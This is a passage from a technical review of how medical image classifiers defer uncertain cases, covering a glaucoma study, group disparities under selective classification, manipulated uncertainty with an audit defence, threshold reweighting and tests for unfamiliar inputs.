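Two of the seven methods learn when to defer. The one-stage method trains a single network with "defer" as an extra label. The two-stage method, which comes from Liu and colleagues' work on computer-aided diagnosis, gives a small network the outputs of an ensemble and two measures of their uncertainty, and the small network returns a diagnosis or "defer". If an ensemble counts as an approximate posterior, the small network is a decision layer on top of one.

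The other five methods put a threshold on uncertainty. They are plain confidence, an ensemble, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. All except plain confidence measure uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability across ten draws.

Wundram and Baumgartner judged each method on the images it kept, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and on healthy eyes. If a method defers the right images, its balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more. On ordinary test images, balanced accuracy rose for plain confidence, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell steadily for dropout. Both learned methods started well but got worse, one after deferring about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. Small changes in their cost settings also greatly changed how many images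 they deferred.

The two-stage layer had learned the shortcut of deferring mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. This may be because Wundram and Baumgartner oversampled glaucoma images during training. When glaucoma is common, most of a model's mistakes are missed cases of it, so a layer can reduce its loss by deferring any image that looks like glaucoma.

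This shortcut improves the accepted-case error rate but worsens balanced accuracy. When the two-stage system deferred nothing, it recognised 44.2% of the glaucomas and 98.1% of the healthy eyes. In 1,000 images with 30 glaucomas, it would make about 35 errors (17 missed glaucomas and 18 false alarms). If it deferred every image that it would otherwise call glaucoma, the accepted-case error rate would fall from 3.5% to 1.7%, but balanced accuracy would fall from 71% to 50%, because the system would miss every glaucoma it kept. A hospital that checked only the accepted-case error rate would approve this system, although all its remaining errors would be missed glaucomas.

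Wundram and Baumgartner then added five levels of blur and five of random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference. With moderate noise, the two-stage layer's balanced accuracy fell at every deferral rate, so it was consistently deferring images it would have classified correctly. Adjusting the one-stage method to defer more images sometimes made it defer fewer. SWAG did best overall. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved with deferral, so three of the five uncertainty methods failed this test too.

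The Bayesian network's uncertainties were so small that workable thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place, which Wundram and Baumgartner considered impractical. A hospital could get around the small scale by setting the threshold by rank, for example at the value that defers the most uncertain 20% of validation images. The closeness of the scores is a harder problem, because a slight shift could move a large share of cases across the threshold.

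A posterior can supply scores other than the variance across draws, which measures disagreement. Chow's rule, for example, uses the error predicted by the average of the draws. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from the earlier one of that name, compared several scores on more than 242,000 retinal photographs covering three diseases. For one network on glaucoma, the error rate averaged over all coverage levels was 0.106 with ensemble disagreement, 0.078 with plain confidence and 0.042 with an average over randomly altered copies of each image. The ranking of the methods changed with the disease and the network. The benchmark didn't include SWAG or learned deferral, so SWAG's success in the smaller study still hasn't been tested a second time.

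The most worrying result came from a camera that supplied no training images. The table gives the share of eyes each method classified correctly when it deferred none.

| Method | Healthy, original data | Glaucoma, original data | Healthy, new camera | Glaucoma, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 93.8% | 53.2% | 84.6% | 4.2% |
| Ensemble | 97.6% | 49.4% | 97.4% | 4.2% |
| SWAG | 84.8% | 70.5% | 21.4% | 70.8% |
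| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 64.6% | 81.2% | 29.2% |
| Bayesian network | 95.8% | 39.0% | 91.5% | 16.7% |
| Learned, one-stage | 85.0% | 64.3% | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| Learned, two-stage | 98.1% | 44.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |

Wundram and Baumgartner considered all seven classifiers unacceptable on the new camera's images and therefore didn't test deferral on them. But deferral matters most when the classifier is useless. The right response here was to defer nearly every image, and accuracy on the kept images doesn't show whether a method did so. A better test would set each method's threshold on the original data and count how many of the new camera's images the method deferred.

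The study covers one dataset, two learned methods and computer-generated corruptions. It is good evidence that a layer trained on an ensemble's outputs can fail badly, but much weaker evidence that uncertainty thresholds are safer in general. Wundram and Baumgartner argue that uncertainty methods can't learn deferral shortcuts because their training doesn't involve deferral. But the classifier can still learn its own shortcut and be confident because of it. When Zhang and colleagues examined one network's confident detections of a collapsed lung, they found that it had focused on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 correct detections and all 8 false alarms.

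### Groups that lose from deferral

Even without any shift, a threshold can improve the average while making things worse for a group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, the system accepts right answers with margins of at least $\tau$ and wrong answers with margins of at most $-\tau$, so its accuracy on accepted cases is

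$$A(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\text{margin} \ge \tau)}{\Pr(\text{margin} \ge \tau) + \Pr(\text{margin} \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, a threshold of 1 accepts only answers with at least 88% confidence.

| Average margin of the group | Accuracy without deferral | Accuracy on accepted cases | Share accepted |
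|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

If the group in the top row makes up 95% of patients and the group in the bottom row 5%, the threshold raises overall accuracy from 91% to 97% but lowers accuracy in the smaller group from 40% to 32%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

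Related patterns appeared on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system deferred more. On a language task, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Models can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis. Deferral helped these patients little and sometimes made their results worse. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximate posterior, gave similar results to plain confidence, so it didn't solve the problem.

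More recently, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found the same problem in intensive care, where the task was to predict 25 conditions from patients' records and chest X-rays. The study measured how often a patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it. For the main model, this figure was 0.739 on all cases but 0.705 when averaged over a range of deferral rates. Temperature scaling left the average at 0.705. Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised it to 0.764, even though the usual calibration error more than doubled. The figure can fall while the error rate on accepted cases also falls, as balanced accuracy does in the glaucoma arithmetic.

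Too much deferral can also harm a group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so their members lose the benefit of the system more often. Deferral rates don't always differ much between groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicts students' answers deferred 19–22% of cases across genders, but 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones.

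Two groups of scans can have the same deferral rate without being equally safe. If the system defers only the damaged scans, it defers none of the clear scans and none of the older machine's scans, even though its error rates on those two groups are very different. A hospital therefore needs both the deferral rate and the error rate on accepted cases for each group.

Jones and colleagues' remedy changes the model instead of the threshold. They trained it to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which requires group labels during training. Deferral then improved accuracy in every group, though small disparities remained on two datasets. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes deferring only when the data rule out every fixed answer for a subgroup, so that small groups don't face extra deferrals merely for being small. This rule protects against excessive deferral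 but doesn't limit errors.

### Manipulated uncertainty

People can also alter inputs on purpose to make a wrong answer look certain, so that the system accepts it. They can also make a right answer look uncertain, which wastes a reviewer's time and, if the queue is full, may let a risky case through without review. A statistical certificate doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. If one altered input gets past a threshold certified at 2%, an attacker can submit it repeatedly.

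The organisation that runs a model can also manipulate the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that an organisation can make a model artificially uncertain about chosen kinds of case while keeping it accurate overall, which lets the organisation deny people service while appearing cautious. The thesis proposes a defence in which an auditor compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset, and a cryptographic proof confirms that the results come from the model in question. The thesis tests this defence on images and tables of personal data.

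The audit can only find the problem if the reference dataset includes the affected cases. Suppose they make up 1% of it, and the model gets 95% of them right but its confidence is only 60%. They add only 0.35 percentage points to the overall calibration error, which an auditor could easily overlook. Checking them separately would work much better. If the model's accuracy on them were 60%, it would get at least nine out of ten such cases right less than 5% of the time.

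A decision layer that receives the raw input is one more network for an attacker to manipulate. Accepting a case only when both Chow's rule and the layer would accept it should make errors harder to hide, since the attacker has to get both to accept. It would also make deferrals easier to force, since getting either one to defer would be enough.

### Reweighting and updating the threshold

When only the mix of cases changes, a hospital can reuse its old labels by giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. In the earlier example, the older machine's scans rose from 200 to 500 per batch, so their share went from 20% to 38%. Each labelled scan from that machine therefore gets a weight of 1.92, and every other labelled scan gets 0.77. The weighted error rate on accepted scans matches the new rate of 4.25%, and the hospital can calculate it without labelling any new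 scans.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for reweighting to work. The same input must have the same chance of each label as before, and the old data must cover all the new cases. If doctors start to use a different definition of the disease, the weights don't reflect the change, so the estimate is wrong. If the old data contains no labelled scans from a particular machine, there are no scans from that machine to reweight.

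A different correction applies when a disease becomes more common but looks the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) estimates the new frequency in each group from unlabelled cases and adjusts the thresholds. Suppose glaucoma rises from 3% to 10% of patients, and the model gives an eye a 4% chance of having it. Correcting for the new frequency multiplies the odds by about 3.6 and raises the chance to 13%, so a system that defers when its chance of error exceeds 5% should now defer this eye. The correction would be wrong if a new camera had changed how the photographs look.

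A hospital can also leave a safety margin. Basu describes a bound that still holds if the share of cases that are both accepted and wrong rises by a chosen amount. Choosing this amount is difficult. In the example of the older machine, the share rises from 2.7% to 3.9%, so a margin of 1 percentage point would have been too small.

With some labels from the new setting, the hospital can certify the threshold again. Basu's method tests a limit by placing imaginary bets that the error rate is below it, using results from the old setting to decide how much to bet. If the true rate is at the limit, the bets make no money on average, however misleading the old results are, so large winnings are evidence that the rate is lower. The old results reduce the number of new labels required if they resemble the new setting, but the bound is valid whether or not they do.

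The new labels have to come from random audits, so updating is slow. If the system accepts the older machine's scans for three batches before the hospital has enough evidence, about 48 errors will have gone through. The hospital could defer every scan from a new machine while those labels come in.

### Deferring whatever looks unfamiliar

A separate test for unfamiliar inputs can force a deferral however confident the model is. In the linear-regression version of the two-parameter example, if the prior variance is 2, the training inputs varied 19 times as much along the direction (1, −1) as along (1, 1), so the input (1, 1) is 19 times as many standard deviations from the centre of the training data as (1, −1) is. A distance test would easily detect that (1, 1) is unfamiliar, without any labels. The system could then defer unfamiliar inputs and keep the benefit of recalibration on familiar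 ones.

False alarms do little harm if they are rare. A test that flags 1% of familiar cases adds at most 10 deferrals per 1,000 cases, which together count as half an error if each deferral counts as 5% of one. The rate of missed cases is much harder to know, because it depends on inputs that nobody has seen yet. The test also wouldn't help with the older machine's scans, which make up a fifth of the batch, because they are entirely familiar.

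Adjusting confidence by a case's distance from known cases has had mixed results. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested recalibration methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners and different ways of staining tissue. Setting each case's temperature by this distance helped considerably with mammograms from a new scanner, did harm with some methods on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks. In the satellite-image study, replacing the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images. A separate test for unfamiliar inputs avoids this trade-off because it does not change the probabilities for familiar cases.

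### Training on difficult cases

Developers can also add labelled stress cases, such as noisy or blurred copies of old scans, to the layer's training data. These copies need no new labels as long as the damage doesn't change the right answer. But the layer needs an input that distinguishes the stress cases. In the two-parameter example, if 10% of the training cases were like (1, 1) and the layer received only the predictive distribution, it would learn an error rate of 4.9% for both inputs. With a deferral cost of 4%, it would defer everything. Giving it the distance from the training data as a second input would solve this.

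The cases don't necessarily have to resemble the real shift. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved single models' calibration under shift on all eight tasks, but sometimes worsened it on familiar images. A hospital that trains a layer this way should still certify its threshold on cases in their natural proportions.

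For ensembles, the texture photographs often made calibration worse. Recalibrating each member separately and then averaging their predictions helped. Recalibrating the averaged prediction instead, as a decision layer on top of the posterior would, gave better calibration on familiar images for several tasks but worse calibration under shift. This is likely because averaging calibrated members leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on familiar images, and correcting this afterwards raises confidence on all inputs, including those where the members disagree for good reason. Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration but not deferral, so it remains to be tested whether recalibrating the members first also leads the system to defer the right cases.
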